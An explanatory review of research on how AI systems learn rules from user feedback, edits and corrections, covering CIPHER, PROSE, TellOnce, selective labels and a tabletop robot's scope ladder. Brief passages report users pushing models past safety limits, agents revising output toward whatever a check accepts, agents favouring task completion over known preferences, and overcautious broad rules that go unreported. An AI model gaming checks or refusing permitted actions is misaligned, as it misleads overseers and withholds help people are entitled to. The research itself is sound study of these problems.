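Users of chat systems often react to an answer in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled such reactions turn by turn in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. In WildChat, which contains everyday conversations with GPT models, 30 of 34 second messages from users contained feedback. The LMSYS conversations, from a site where people compare models, cannot be used to estimate how common feedback is, because they came from an earlier dataset of conversations selected for containing it. The WildChat figure leaves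 out users who got a bad first answer and never wrote back.

Most of the feedback was negative. Users rephrased their request, asked for something the answer had left out, or pointed out an error, sometimes with a correction. Praise was rare and not always reliable. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise had the lowest average quality, and many came from users trying to get around a model's safety limits, who encouraged it when it complied.

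A user's objection may also fail to reach the log. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to pick out the feedback in these conversations, it found only 36%. About 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints make good training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 requests and trained two older open models on the results. GPT-4o-mini was given either the request alone or the request with the original answer and the user's complaint. The table shows the scores for training on WildChat, where higher is better. MT-Bench uses short questions that people wrote for testing, and WildBench uses longer, harder requests from real users.

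| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long WildBench requests. With LMSYS data, results on the long requests also got worse, but only one of the two models improved on the short questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the requests less closely.

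Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the view that such feedback is too noisy to be very useful. They asked models to improve 1,000 answers from real chats, with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of cases in which the model fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But when only the version written with the complaint fixed the problem, a language model acting as judge chose that version just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Researchers who rely on such judges could easily conclude that feedback doesn't help.

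These percentages for real chats are less reliable than they look. Another language model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It also checked each answer against the complaint, which favors a writer who has read the complaint. The evidence is better for answers in which the researchers had planted errors. Agreement there was 0.81, and feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one.

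Both papers can be right, because repairing one answer is easier than learning a rule for other people's questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort complaints by whether they should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% met that criterion. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. That correction is valid for this user, but making every pasta recipe vegan would overgeneralise it.

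### No verdict on the action not taken

Even an attentive person with a full view can only judge what the system did. Statisticians and economists call a similar difficulty the *selective labels* problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised for machine learning in 2017. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines it as the case in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. Medicine has an older version called verification bias, in which estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be wrong because only some patients receive the definitive test.

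Bail decisions are a common example. A court that wants to predict who will miss their trial can learn only from defendants whom a judge released, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains. The judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the file doesn't mention, so two defendants with identical files, one released and one detained, may have differed in a way that matters, which makes the released one a poor guide to what the other would have done.

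In the notation of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the recorded label is

Y = Z × Y*

where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if anyone observed it and 0 if nobody did. If Y* is 1 for a missed trial, Y is 0 both for a defendant who turned up and for one who stayed in jail. A learner that looks only at Y makes the same mistake as one that reads silence as approval. The record has to keep Z as well.

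*Propensity weighting* corrects for uneven observation by weighting each observed case by the inverse of its chance of being observed. In the opening example, each factual correction counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 errors and each correction of tone as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, which recovers the true total of 100 errors of each kind. Weighting also makes the totals more sensitive to mistakes. One unjustified factual correction counts as five errors. If reviewers caught only 10% of factual errors instead of the assumed 20%, the log would contain ten corrections and the weighted total would be 50, half the true number. Someone also has to measure the catch rates, usually through an audit.

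Weighting cannot correct for kinds of cases that have no chance of being observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such cases are common when people do the selecting, because experts always screen out the ones they find obvious. Weights calculated from the file will also be wrong if the judge acted on something that isn't in it.

A model that predicts the human decision instead of the outcome can be trained on every case, since every decision is on record, but it also learns any mistakes the staff make. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated the situation at child-maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome is known only for cases that staff screen in. Hiding the other outcomes made every method that used outcomes less accurate but did not affect the model of human decisions.

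### Permissions inferred from access logs

Computer security researchers also try to infer rules from logs, but their logs record access rather than corrections. In attribute-based access control, a rule grants permission according to the attributes of people and files. For example, it might let anyone working on a project read that project's non-proprietary tasks. Writing such rules by hand is slow, so researchers try to *mine* them from records of who has opened what.

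Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, note that these records give only a lower bound on what people may do. An employee who has never opened a file may still have the right to. Their algorithm starts from individual log entries, widens them into general rules, and looks for a set of rules with a low total penalty:

penalty = size of the rules + w₁ × (unlogged permissions granted ÷ number of users) + w₂ × (share of logged uses refused)

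The user chooses the weights w₁ and w₂, and the right values can't be determined from the log. The last term lets the rules deny some logged uses, in case the log contains access that nobody should have had. If w₁ is very high, the rules copy the log and deny ordinary requests that nobody has made yet. If it is low, the method picks a rule such as "everyone in the department" because it is short, and that rule lets in people who should stay out.

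Sparse logs make overly permissive rules hard to detect. Suppose a rule would allow 100 different requests, and the log contains seven of them, all legitimate. The rule fits the log, but the log contains no evidence about whether the other 93 should be allowed. *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs* (Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin, 2018) addresses this problem. In his thesis, Cotrini presents an algorithm called Rhapsody. He says it is guaranteed to find exactly the rules that are significant, reliable and succinct, and argues that other miners offer no such guarantee.

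The 7% in this example is realistic, since the sparse logs used in *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) covered the same share of possible requests. Rules mined from those logs correctly authorised at least 40% of future requests, and sometimes 80%, so they also refused many legitimate ones. The paper recommends using such tools to help administrators, not replace them. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) likewise cites the view that every mined policy needs human revision.

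Most access systems deny any request that no rule covers. An employee who is wrongly refused will probably call the help desk, but one who has too much access has no reason to complain. With a household robot, the mistake that goes unreported is excessive caution.

### The broad rule that hides its own error

Suppose that after being told "Not there", the robot concludes that drinks don't belong anywhere on the table and starts leaving glasses on the kitchen counter. The person may fetch them without saying anything, and the robot never tries a spot on the table that the person might approve. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a robot that refrained from acting likewise received no feedback.

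People object when a narrow rule lets through a bad placement, but rarely when a broad rule blocks a good one. Ordinary corrections therefore tend to remove the narrow rules and leave the broad ones in place. Complaints fall as this happens, and an engineer could mistake the drop for progress.

The robot can find out whether its rule is too strict by deliberately trying something the rule forbids. In Zhang and colleagues' scoring, an acceptable placement earns 1 point, an unacceptable one loses 1, and holding off scores 0. If the robot thinks a placement has a probability p of being acceptable, trying it earns 2p − 1 points on average. That average is negative when p is below 50%, so a robot that considers only the current job will never try such a placement and won't find out if its estimate is wrong.

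At p = 0.3, a trial loses 0.4 points on average. But it has a 30% chance of finding a placement that earns a point on every later job, so it is worth making if there are at least two more such jobs and the verdict is reliable. If a bad placement lost 10 points, because the glass might tip into the laptop, the same trial would be worth making only if there were at least 23 later jobs.

Asking is safer than experimenting. In Zhang and colleagues' studies, the robot could give up half a point to ask which available actions were acceptable in the current situation, up to three times in a run of 40 jobs. It also received verdicts on every option for the first four jobs, before scoring began. These gave it some evidence about placements it might otherwise have avoided, but somebody would have to judge every option for each of those jobs. Zhang and colleagues caution that counting questions does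 not measure the effort of answering them.

Teegavarapu and colleagues give their robot a bonus for actions that people took when they intervened, so it tries those actions more often. The robot separately estimates the value of those actions from task success alone, and the bonus has less influence as interventions become rarer. This works because a robot can measure whether it has completed a manipulation task. A household robot can't measure whether a glass is in the right place, so it still depends on someone in the household to tell it.

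## Turning corrections into written rules

Suppose someone deletes two chatty opening lines from a draft email to her manager. A language model can compare the two versions, write the note "prefers formal emails without small talk", and read that note before it drafts her next email. The same edit also supports "prefers short emails" or "wants no small talk with this manager". Whichever note the model writes becomes the rule for later emails, and she may never see it.

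Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) explain why developers might want such notes in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. Notes avoid the expense of retraining a separate copy of a model for each user and the risk of undoing the original model's safety testing.

### From an edit to a stored preference

Gao and colleagues' framework, PRELUDE, treats writing assistance as a series of rounds in which the user supplies a context, such as an article to summarise, the model writes a draft, and the user edits it. Each round is scored by *edit distance*, the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) one must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text. The aim is to keep the total edit distance low, and the model learns during the rounds rather than in a separate training phase.

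Their algorithm, CIPHER, works like this:

1. It turns the new context into a list of numbers and finds the one or five past contexts whose numbers are most similar.
2. It fetches the preference stored with each of them. If there are five, a language model condenses them into one description.
3. The model writes a draft under an instruction that the user has this preference.
4. The user edits the draft. If the edit distance is above a threshold, a language model compares the two versions and writes a preference that would explain the edit.
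5. CIPHER stores the new preference with the context. If the user changed little or nothing, it stores the preference it has just used.

The last step treats little or no editing as approval. If a user sends a draft without reading it, CIPHER attaches its old guess about the user's preferences to the new document and may retrieve it again later. Gao and colleagues chose this approach because a model that has to explain a minimal edit will answer that the user has no preference.

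They tested CIPHER with GPT-4 simulating a user who preferred different styles for different kinds of documents: brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages, tweets with emojis for paper abstracts, and playful stories for news articles. CIPHER wasn't told which kind of document it was given. The table shows the total edit distance over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
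|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER with five retrieved preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

On summaries, learning a single preference for all documents worked worse than learning nothing. The user wanted incompatible things from different documents, so any one description would overgeneralise. CIPHER did better because it stored each preference with its context. It closed about 72% of the gap between learning nothing and knowing the true preference on emails, but only 37% on summaries.

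Its notes also mixed preferences meant for different kinds of text. After 19 rounds, a note for Wikipedia pages asked for bullet points and a "Narrative Q&A Style", although this user wanted questions and answers only for film reviews. By round 124, the question-and-answer format was gone.

Gao and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the notes, counting a note as correct if it resembled the user's true preference for that kind of document more than it resembled the user's other preferences. On emails, where guessing would score 25%, the four versions of CIPHER scored between 36% and 49%. The version that needed the least editing had the least accurate notes, and the version that needed the most editing had the most accurate. With three runs and wide variation between them, that ordering could be chance. Still, it raises doubt about whether a drop in editing means the model has found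 the right rule.

### What the number of edits measures

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, the paper on PROSE, the method that infers taste from people's own texts, examined this doubt. In its experiment, writing agents received every possible subset of PRELUDE's true preferences, so some knew all of a user's preferences and others almost none. If edit distance were a good measure, the text from agents that knew more would need much less editing.

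The correlation between edit distance and the accuracy of the inferred preferences was only −0.43, where −1 would be perfect. On emails alone it was −0.26. When the simulated user wrote a text from scratch and the researchers measured its distance from the agent's text, the correlation fell to −0.09. Two people can follow the same style instructions and use few of the same words. PRELUDE's user also accepts or rejects a draft as a whole before editing it, so a draft that meets most of the preferences may be accepted without edits, leaving the agent no reason to learn the rest.

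PRELUDE's accuracy score had problems too. On the email task, a baseline that learned nothing and always submitted an empty description identified the user's preferences more accurately than any learner, even though the researchers had told every method the document type. They think this is probably because the preferences overlap. One kind of email should be "informal" and another "casual", while two others should both have a professional tone and a closing, so a reasonable description of one preference can easily be closer to another. Gao and colleagues' own figures of 36% to 49% were above chance on the same task, so the score also seems to depend on the set-up.

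The PROSE team therefore built a new benchmark, PLUME. Its user writes a separate version of each text, and its preferences overlap less and differ from what models do by default. GPT-4o plays the user and also gives two scores. One measures how far a text exhibits each true preference, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the other measures how similar the inferred description is to the true one. The scores correlate at 0.73, but part of this agreement may come from GPT-4o applying its own reading of words like "sharply critical" in all three roles.

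### Testing a description before storing it

CIPHER explains an edit once and keeps the explanation, whereas PROSE tests and revises its description of the user's taste. It writes a text using the current description, compares the result with what the user wrote, revises the description and writes again. It stops when the texts match, the description no longer changes or it reaches a limit (five rounds in the experiments). It then checks the parts of the description against earlier samples, as described above.

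Averaged over four language models, CIPHER scored about 40% on PLUME and PROSE scored 73%, where 0% is writing with no knowledge of the user and 100% is writing with the user's true preferences. About two thirds of that 33-point difference came from PROSE's better-worded prompts, not from refining and checking. A version of PROSE that used those prompts but guessed only once, as CIPHER does, reached 61%. Checking the parts against earlier samples added less than two points. The discarded parts, such as "be concise and direct", mostly described what the model would have done anyway.

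Showing the model the user's earlier texts without a description reached 84%, and adding PROSE's description to the texts raised this to 88%. A written preference is easier to inspect, and PROSE needs about a tenth as much text in the prompt at writing time, but on average the raw examples conveyed more about the user's taste than the description did.

The descriptions improved much less than the writing. The judge rated their similarity to the true preferences at 1.49 out of 4 for PROSE and 1.46 for the five-preference version of CIPHER. With GPT-4o, the most capable of the four models, the difference on summaries was larger (1.98 against 1.43). An assistant can evidently write text that suits a user even when its description of the user's preferences is not very accurate.

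In the logs, when a user wanted texts in the style of a tweet, models tended to write rules such as "use emojis for emphasis" and "use 1-2 specific hashtags". Both rules fit the samples, but they are proxies for the style, since a good tweet may have no hashtag and a 900-word essay can have two. PROSE did better on tone, while raw examples worked best for preferences about the whole form of a text.

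### From an objection to a rule with a scope

A user who objects in words may give the reason for a correction and some of its limits, whereas the system has to infer the reason for an edit. Zhou and colleagues designed TellOnce, an add-on for coding agents, around such objections. In one of their examples, a user says, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed."

TellOnce first uses a language model to check the user's message, without the rest of the conversation, for any sign of a lasting requirement. The model also flags unclear cases. A second call reads the recent conversation and identifies what the user rejects, what remains acceptable and what might apply again, quoting the user exactly. TellOnce treats this interpretation as a hypothesis. Another call compares it with the user's words and the rules already in the library, then decides whether to add,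 revise, replace, split, postpone or reject a rule.

Small differences in wording can determine whether an instruction becomes a lasting rule. "Refactor this file" is a task, and "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a limit that ends with the task, but "In this project, do not add new dependencies" immediately becomes a rule for the project. If the library already contains a rule to answer concisely, "be detailed this time" doesn't change that rule, while "from now on, be more detailed" does. TellOnce attaches an exception to the rule it modifies and deletes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back.

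Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions on 192 instructions based on recurring behaviours in real correction logs. The system stored none of the 48 instructions that applied only to the current task, and it held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they should apply. It stored 113 of the 120 lasting requirements, and two judges agreed that it had preserved the behaviour, scope and trigger in 105 of them. The system also had to reconcile 16 real corrections with existing rules. It chose the right kind of update for 15, but also identified the right rule to update in only 13. Most errors occurred when several existing rules were similar.

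TellOnce will write a rule after one clear statement, but some users would want more evidence than that. In *Promptile*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and interviewed them about which instructions they would want a system to reuse. Participants counted a wording as a preference only if it consistently produced good results. One participant first asked for a narrative presentation that newcomers could follow, then refined this to "storytelling expression for academic settings" and used that wording from then on. A system that stored the first wording would have kept an instruction the participant no longer used.

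Bugbot, Cursor's commercial code reviewer, also waits to adopt a candidate rule until developers' reactions give it enough support. The delay should filter out passing remarks, though a developer may have to repeat a correction that was clear the first time. Waiting doesn't help with faults that nobody reacts to, such as factual errors that reviewers overlook.

### Having a rule and following it

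A correct rule in the library is of little use if the agent ignores it. To measure the access–compliance gap, Zhou and colleagues studied 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. They found 142 cases in which the agent had done something the user had corrected. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had removed its temporary files before finishing. They left the preference out of each task's instructions and ran six models with different kinds of access to the user's past corrections.

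| What the agent had | Share of checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a system that retrieves notes from past conversations | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, compiled with explicit criteria and checked | 70.1% |

Agents given every rule still failed almost half the checks. Selecting the relevant rules made no real difference, so the length of the list was probably not the main problem. In some failures, the agent recognised the preference but put finishing the job first. Compiling the rules raised the pass rate by 16 points, but it both changed the form of the rules and added a checker, so it is unclear which change helped. Even then, three in ten checks failed. The exact percentages are specific to one user's habits.

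The main experiments tested the whole process. Simulated users with three different sets of preferences corrected the agents on one group of tasks. The researchers then froze each system's memory and tested the agents on other tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from ClawArena, which has long work scenarios with changing files, and from the group travel planning part of MemoryArena. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent violated at least one applicable preference, so lower is better. PGMem, which stores what it learns about a user as a graph, was the strongest competing system.

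| Benchmark and agent | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 |

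TellOnce had the fewest violations throughout, and agents using it completed about as many tasks as agents using the other systems. Its lead over PGMem ranged from 3 to 42 points, and the 3-point lead is smaller than the variation between simulated users.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the agents with TellOnce's rules as plain text and no checks, which separates the effect of the rules from the effect of enforcing them. For GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, violations fell from 73.6% with PGMem to 54.6% with all of TellOnce's rules as text, 49.8% with only the relevant ones, and 34.7% with checks and revisions. Better rules and better enforcement contributed roughly equally. On the travel tasks, the same agent's violation rate was already down to 14.3% with the relevant rules as text, and checking lowered it by less than a percentage point.

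A third experiment used corrections about how to do a coding task well, not personal preferences. After 60 tasks, TellOnce raised the quality of the agents' first attempts at new tasks by just under two points out of 100. A simulated user then gave further feedback in each new conversation, and by the end TellOnce's lead was 0.6 points for Luna and 5.4 for Sol.

### When the check becomes the proxy

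To enforce a rule, TellOnce has to turn it into a test that can be run, and the test may differ from the rule. For the rule about workaround comments, the easiest test would look for any comment beside the workaround. It would pass a file in which the agent had replaced the explanation with "workaround, do not remove". A test for the original wording would reject an explanation that the agent had merely rephrased. Because the agent revises its work when a test fails, its output drifts towards whatever the test accepts.

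Zhou and colleagues limit this risk in several ways. The compiler, a language model that writes the checks, must keep the rule's meaning, scope and exceptions, and may not simplify the requirement to make it easier to verify. Ordinary program code can check only three kinds of rule: required fields in a structured reply, a word limit, and a required value for a field. A language model judges everything else against written criteria. For the comment rule, the criterion is that the reason for the workaround must remain understandable. The checker needs the text from before and after the edit. If the earlier text is missing, it returns "unknown", which does not count as compliance.

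Every check must also pass validation. The compiler writes three to nine cases that comply with, violate or fall outside the rule. A separate model call receives the rule, the check and the cases, but not the compiler's answers. It judges whether the check is faithful to the rule and labels each case. Any disagreement is enough to reject the check. If the labels agree, TellOnce runs the check on every case and activates it only if all the results are right. The compiler gets up to three rounds of revision. If the check still fails, a clear rule stays in the library as advice without a check, and an ambiguous one becomes inactive.

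Small test cases can reveal when a check differs from the intended rule. A reworded explanation exposes a check that demands the old wording, and a comment that gives no reason exposes a check that accepts any comment. In a test with 31 rules, the compiler correctly declined to write checks for all 19 that nobody could have judged from the available evidence. Eight of the other 12 got a check that passed all its cases. The language-model checker was right on 45 of a separate set of 48 pieces of work.

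But the compiler writes both the check and the cases used to validate it, so validation catches only the misreadings those cases cover. The reviewer is a separate call to the same model. In the main experiments, GPT-6 Luna interpreted the corrections, wrote and reviewed the checks, ran them, simulated the user and scored the finished work. The scorer did not see the check results, but if GPT-6 Luna applies its own standard for "concise", the agent will revise its answers to meet that standard and the scorer will then reward them. Agents with Mem0 or PGMem had no checker to revise against. The measured part of TellOnce's lead that comes from checking may therefore be inflated, which human scoring of the same outputs could test.

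An agent can appeal a judgment once per reply by supplying evidence, and another call decides the appeal. The ruling applies only to that reply and doesn't change the stored rule, so a faulty check can still reject the next good answer. The released TellOnce plugin for Claude Code also provides less enforcement than the experiments did. Its language-model checks raise alerts for later turns, and only its deterministic checks can block a reply.

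### A few principles for many choices

TellOnce builds a library one objection at a time. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to get rules from a whole collection of past choices between pairs of outputs. The name refers to Constitutional AI, in which developers begin with written principles and a model applies them. The inverse problem is to begin with the choices and find the principles:

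choose c, with at most n principles, to maximise agreement(p₀, p_M(c))

p₀ denotes the choices in the original data, and p_M(c) denotes the choices a language model M makes when given a set of principles c, called the constitution. Agreement is the percentage of pairs for which the two choices match.

A language model first proposes principles that might explain the choices. An embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, then groups similar proposals. The algorithm keeps one principle from each group, tests these principles and filters them according to the results. Without a limit, a constitution could grow into a list of special cases, so the limit n forces the algorithm to summarise.

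High agreement, sometimes called reconstruction accuracy, shows that these principles and this model together reproduce the recorded choices, but not that people chose for those reasons. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of emails and always pick the more polite one, which is also the longer one in 950 pairs. The rule "choose the longer email" then reaches 95% agreement. If the data contains only those 950 pairs, the length and politeness rules both score 100%.

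The model's existing preferences can also raise the score. If M already favours polite emails, it will reproduce most of these choices with an irrelevant constitution or with none, so researchers need to compare the score with the one M gets without a constitution. An average can also hide disagreement between people. If four fifths of the choices come from people who like short answers and the rest from people who like long ones, "choose the shorter answer" scores 80% but is wrong for everyone who likes long answers.

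This method can be useful even when it recovers a proxy. *Inverse Constitutional AI* presents a constitution with high agreement as a way to learn about annotators' preferences and biases. If annotators picked longer answers regardless of content, "choose the longer answer" is an accurate and useful description of the data, but adopting it as a standing rule would be a mistake.

### Simulated users and real ones

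The main results for CIPHER, PROSE and TellOnce come from tests in which language models played the user. The CIPHER and PROSE papers also include small studies in which people judged or edited finished outputs, but the systems did not learn from their corrections. In the CIPHER study, three people edited 20 summaries to fit a preference they were given, and made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's texts as to texts written with the true preference. In the PROSE study, 16 people preferred PROSE combined with examples to examples alone in 69% of comparisons.

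Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran similar experiments with human and simulated users. The system summarised Wikipedia articles, and the user revised each summary for a particular audience, such as busy managers or children watching television. One version of the system learned nothing, another saw the last five pairs of summaries and edits, and a third kept a written list of inferred preferences.

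With GPT-4o as the user, both learning methods beat the baseline after one edited summary and then stopped improving. With human users, the version that was given past edits did not improve significantly over ten summaries. The version with the written list did improve (p = 0.003), but only eight people used it, and all of them seemed to have mostly cut sentences and rewritten little. Gröner and Chiou attribute the improvement to fatigue and low effort, and conclude that neither method benefited people.

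GPT-4o's edits were easier to learn from than people's because its style was more extreme and more consistent. Its summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's, and scored higher on a standard measure of readability. People's edits also led to some useless notes. The system correctly recorded that a user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record the length before or after, and later summaries were no shorter.

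This result suggests caution about the methods but doesn't settle whether they work. Gröner and Chiou used simplified algorithms without CIPHER's retrieval of similar contexts, and tested only one model, from 2024. Their analysis included only 30 of the 76 recruits. They excluded 16 people for leaving the first summary unchanged, which they took as a lack of effort. A looser filter did not change the conclusions much. Outside an experiment, though, some ordinary users accept mediocre drafts, and a system that learns from edits has to work for them too.

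Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated user with real correction histories from five AI researchers. They picked 357 moments at which a researcher had corrected an agent and 433 at which the researcher had not. The simulated user produced a correction at 95% of the first group and none at 94% of the second. But a written rule has to capture the reason for a correction, and when the simulated user had something to correct, it identified the preference behind the researcher's objection only 67% of the time.

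The nearly even mix of moments with and without corrections also makes the simulation look more accurate than it would if corrections were rarer. If people correct an agent at one moment in 20, the same error rates mean that more than half of the simulated corrections would come when the real person said nothing. Agents that learn from this simulated user get far more instruction than most people would give them.

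Evidence from people with preferences of their own is still scarce. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps organise seminars. It turns the organiser's edits into written policies, email templates and *stop hooks*, which make the agent pause and ask. In their example, a speaker asks to appear by Zoom and no policy covers the request, so the system asks the organiser, who types "Zoom is allowed". The system then adds a rule that lets later speakers do the same, although the organiser may have meant only this speaker.

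Ten people used the system with simulated speakers on two consecutive days. Their ratings of the effort fell from 3.2 to 1.9 out of 7, just short of statistical significance, and their reliance on the system rose from 4.9 to 5.75. Two organisers then used it for three real events, each with 6 to 11 invited speakers. They had prepared their policies in simulations based on the real invitees but still had to adjust the policies and tone once the replies came in. They approved every action themselves, so these events could not show how the policies would have worked unsupervised.

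In the study with simulated speakers, participants became more comfortable letting the agent send invitations on its own, but no more comfortable letting it send emails that clarified a misunderstanding. One participant explained that such emails usually concern things not in the plan or the policies.

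## How far a correction applies in new situations

After a person says "Not there", the robot will never see exactly the same table again. The laptop will have moved a few centimetres, or somebody will have left a book beside it. To use the correction, the robot has to treat some of these differences as unimportant, and the differences it ignores determine which new situations the correction applies to.

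A robot that relies on a memory of past cases applies a verdict to situations that resemble the original. If it compares camera images, it will probably avoid the same spot after the laptop has shifted slightly. It may also avoid that spot after someone has taken the laptop away, because most of the picture looks the same. A robot that has learned a rule applies the verdict to every case that shares a feature. It can follow "Keep drinks away from laptops" in a room it has never entered, provided it recognises the laptop. But if it has settled on the edge rule, it will repeat its mistake at every table in the house.

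### The size principle

People often generalise less far when the examples they have seen are close together. A doctor who has measured a hormone at 60 in one healthy patient might guess that 70 is healthy too. Once the doctor has seen three healthy patients with levels of 60, 62 and 61, that guess looks less safe, even though no one has seen an unhealthy patient with a level of 70.

Bayesian models of human learning explain this with the *size principle*. Suppose somebody picks n examples at random from the cases that a rule h covers. If the rule covers |h| cases, the probability of getting those particular examples is

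P(examples | h) = (1 ÷ |h|)ⁿ

provided the rule covers all of them, and zero if it doesn't. A rule that covers 10 cases gives each example a probability of 1/10, and a rule that covers 100 gives it 1/100. One example therefore favours the narrow rule by 10 to 1, and three examples favour it by 1,000 to 1. If the broad rule were the true one, it would be a strange coincidence for all three examples to fall among the same ten cases.

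Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the task made this kind of sampling explicit, but still not consistently.

Corrections rarely arise in this way. Suppose a narrow rule forbids ten spots around the laptop and a broad rule forbids 100 spots across the table. The robot habitually puts glasses beside the laptop, and the person objects three times. The robot would have chosen those three spots under either rule, so each objection is equally probable under both. The odds therefore stay at 1 to 1, whereas the size principle would put them at 1,000 to 1 for the narrow rule. The objections are close together because of the robot's habit, so they give no information about where the forbidden area ends.

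If the robot tries a spot that only the broad rule forbids and the person says "yes", the odds in favour of the narrow rule increase 19-fold, at the 5% error rate used earlier. Without that feedback, how broad a rule the robot learns depends on the probabilities it started with.

The size principle is better justified when the person picks the example, such as by moving the glass themselves or handing over three sample emails. In the earlier example with ten spots, it gave the edge rule a 65% probability because that rule allowed fewer spots. The edge rule was wrong, so even when the person picks the example, the principle is only as reliable as the assumption about how they chose it. It also doesn't help to choose between a proxy and an intended rule that cover the same number of cases.

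### Combining memory and rules

In CRAFT, Zhang and colleagues avoid committing the robot to one reach in advance. Their method, the *scope ladder*, uses three predictors, each of which estimates the probability that an action is acceptable:

- The memory predictor finds the three past verdicts on the same action whose camera images most resemble the current one, and takes a vote in which closer matches count for more.
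- The rule predictor starts with about 1,800 candidate rules for each site. Some concern an object's colour or kind, others its position, whether anything stands near the target, or whether a particular object is present. Some combine several conditions. The robot updates the probability of every rule after each verdict, then adds up the probabilities of the rules that allow the action.
- The open predictor fits a simple statistical model to the objects, colours and positions that the camera reports. It can pick up patterns that none of the 1,800 rules describes.

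The robot starts by giving the rule predictor 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each. It then adjusts the weights according to how well each predictor anticipated the verdicts:

weight ∝ starting weight × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that the predictor gave to the first verdict before learning it, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Suppose the memory predictor gives each of the next four verdicts a probability of 0.9 and the rule predictor gives each 0.6. Each verdict then multiplies the memory predictor's weight, relative to the rule predictor's, by 1.5, so four verdicts multiply it by about 5. The memory predictor started with a third of the rule predictor's weight and now has about 1.7 times as much.

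These weights cover the whole run of jobs, so rules that gained a high weight in new scenes can override an exact precedent in a familiar one, even when the camera has misread the colour a rule depends on. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a gate that makes the robot ignore the rules and use memory alone if it has already received a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical image.

The robot then takes the action with the highest probability if that probability is at least 50%, and otherwise holds off. The version allowed to ask questions asks one instead when the probability is between 25% and 75%, as long as it has questions left.

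### Results at 150 simulated sites

The main study used 150 simulated tabletop sites, each with a hidden rule about which object to move or where to put it. Zhang and colleagues fixed the analysis and the criteria for success before generating the data. In one condition every scene was new, and in the other about 62% of jobs repeated an earlier scene. The table shows the average score per job on the earlier scale, where an acceptable action earns 1 point.

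| Method | New scenes | Repeated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.490 | 0.597 |
| Scope ladder | 0.564 | 0.650 |
| Memory alone, with questions | 0.532 | 0.651 |
| Scope ladder, with questions | 0.583 | 0.681 |
| True rule known | 0.864 | 0.853 |

Without questions, the ladder led by 0.074 on new scenes (95% interval 0.042 to 0.108), or just under three points over 36 scored jobs. When both methods could ask questions, the ladder asked fewer on new scenes (1.65 per run against 2.79) and took 14% fewer wrong actions, compared with 27% fewer on repeated scenes.

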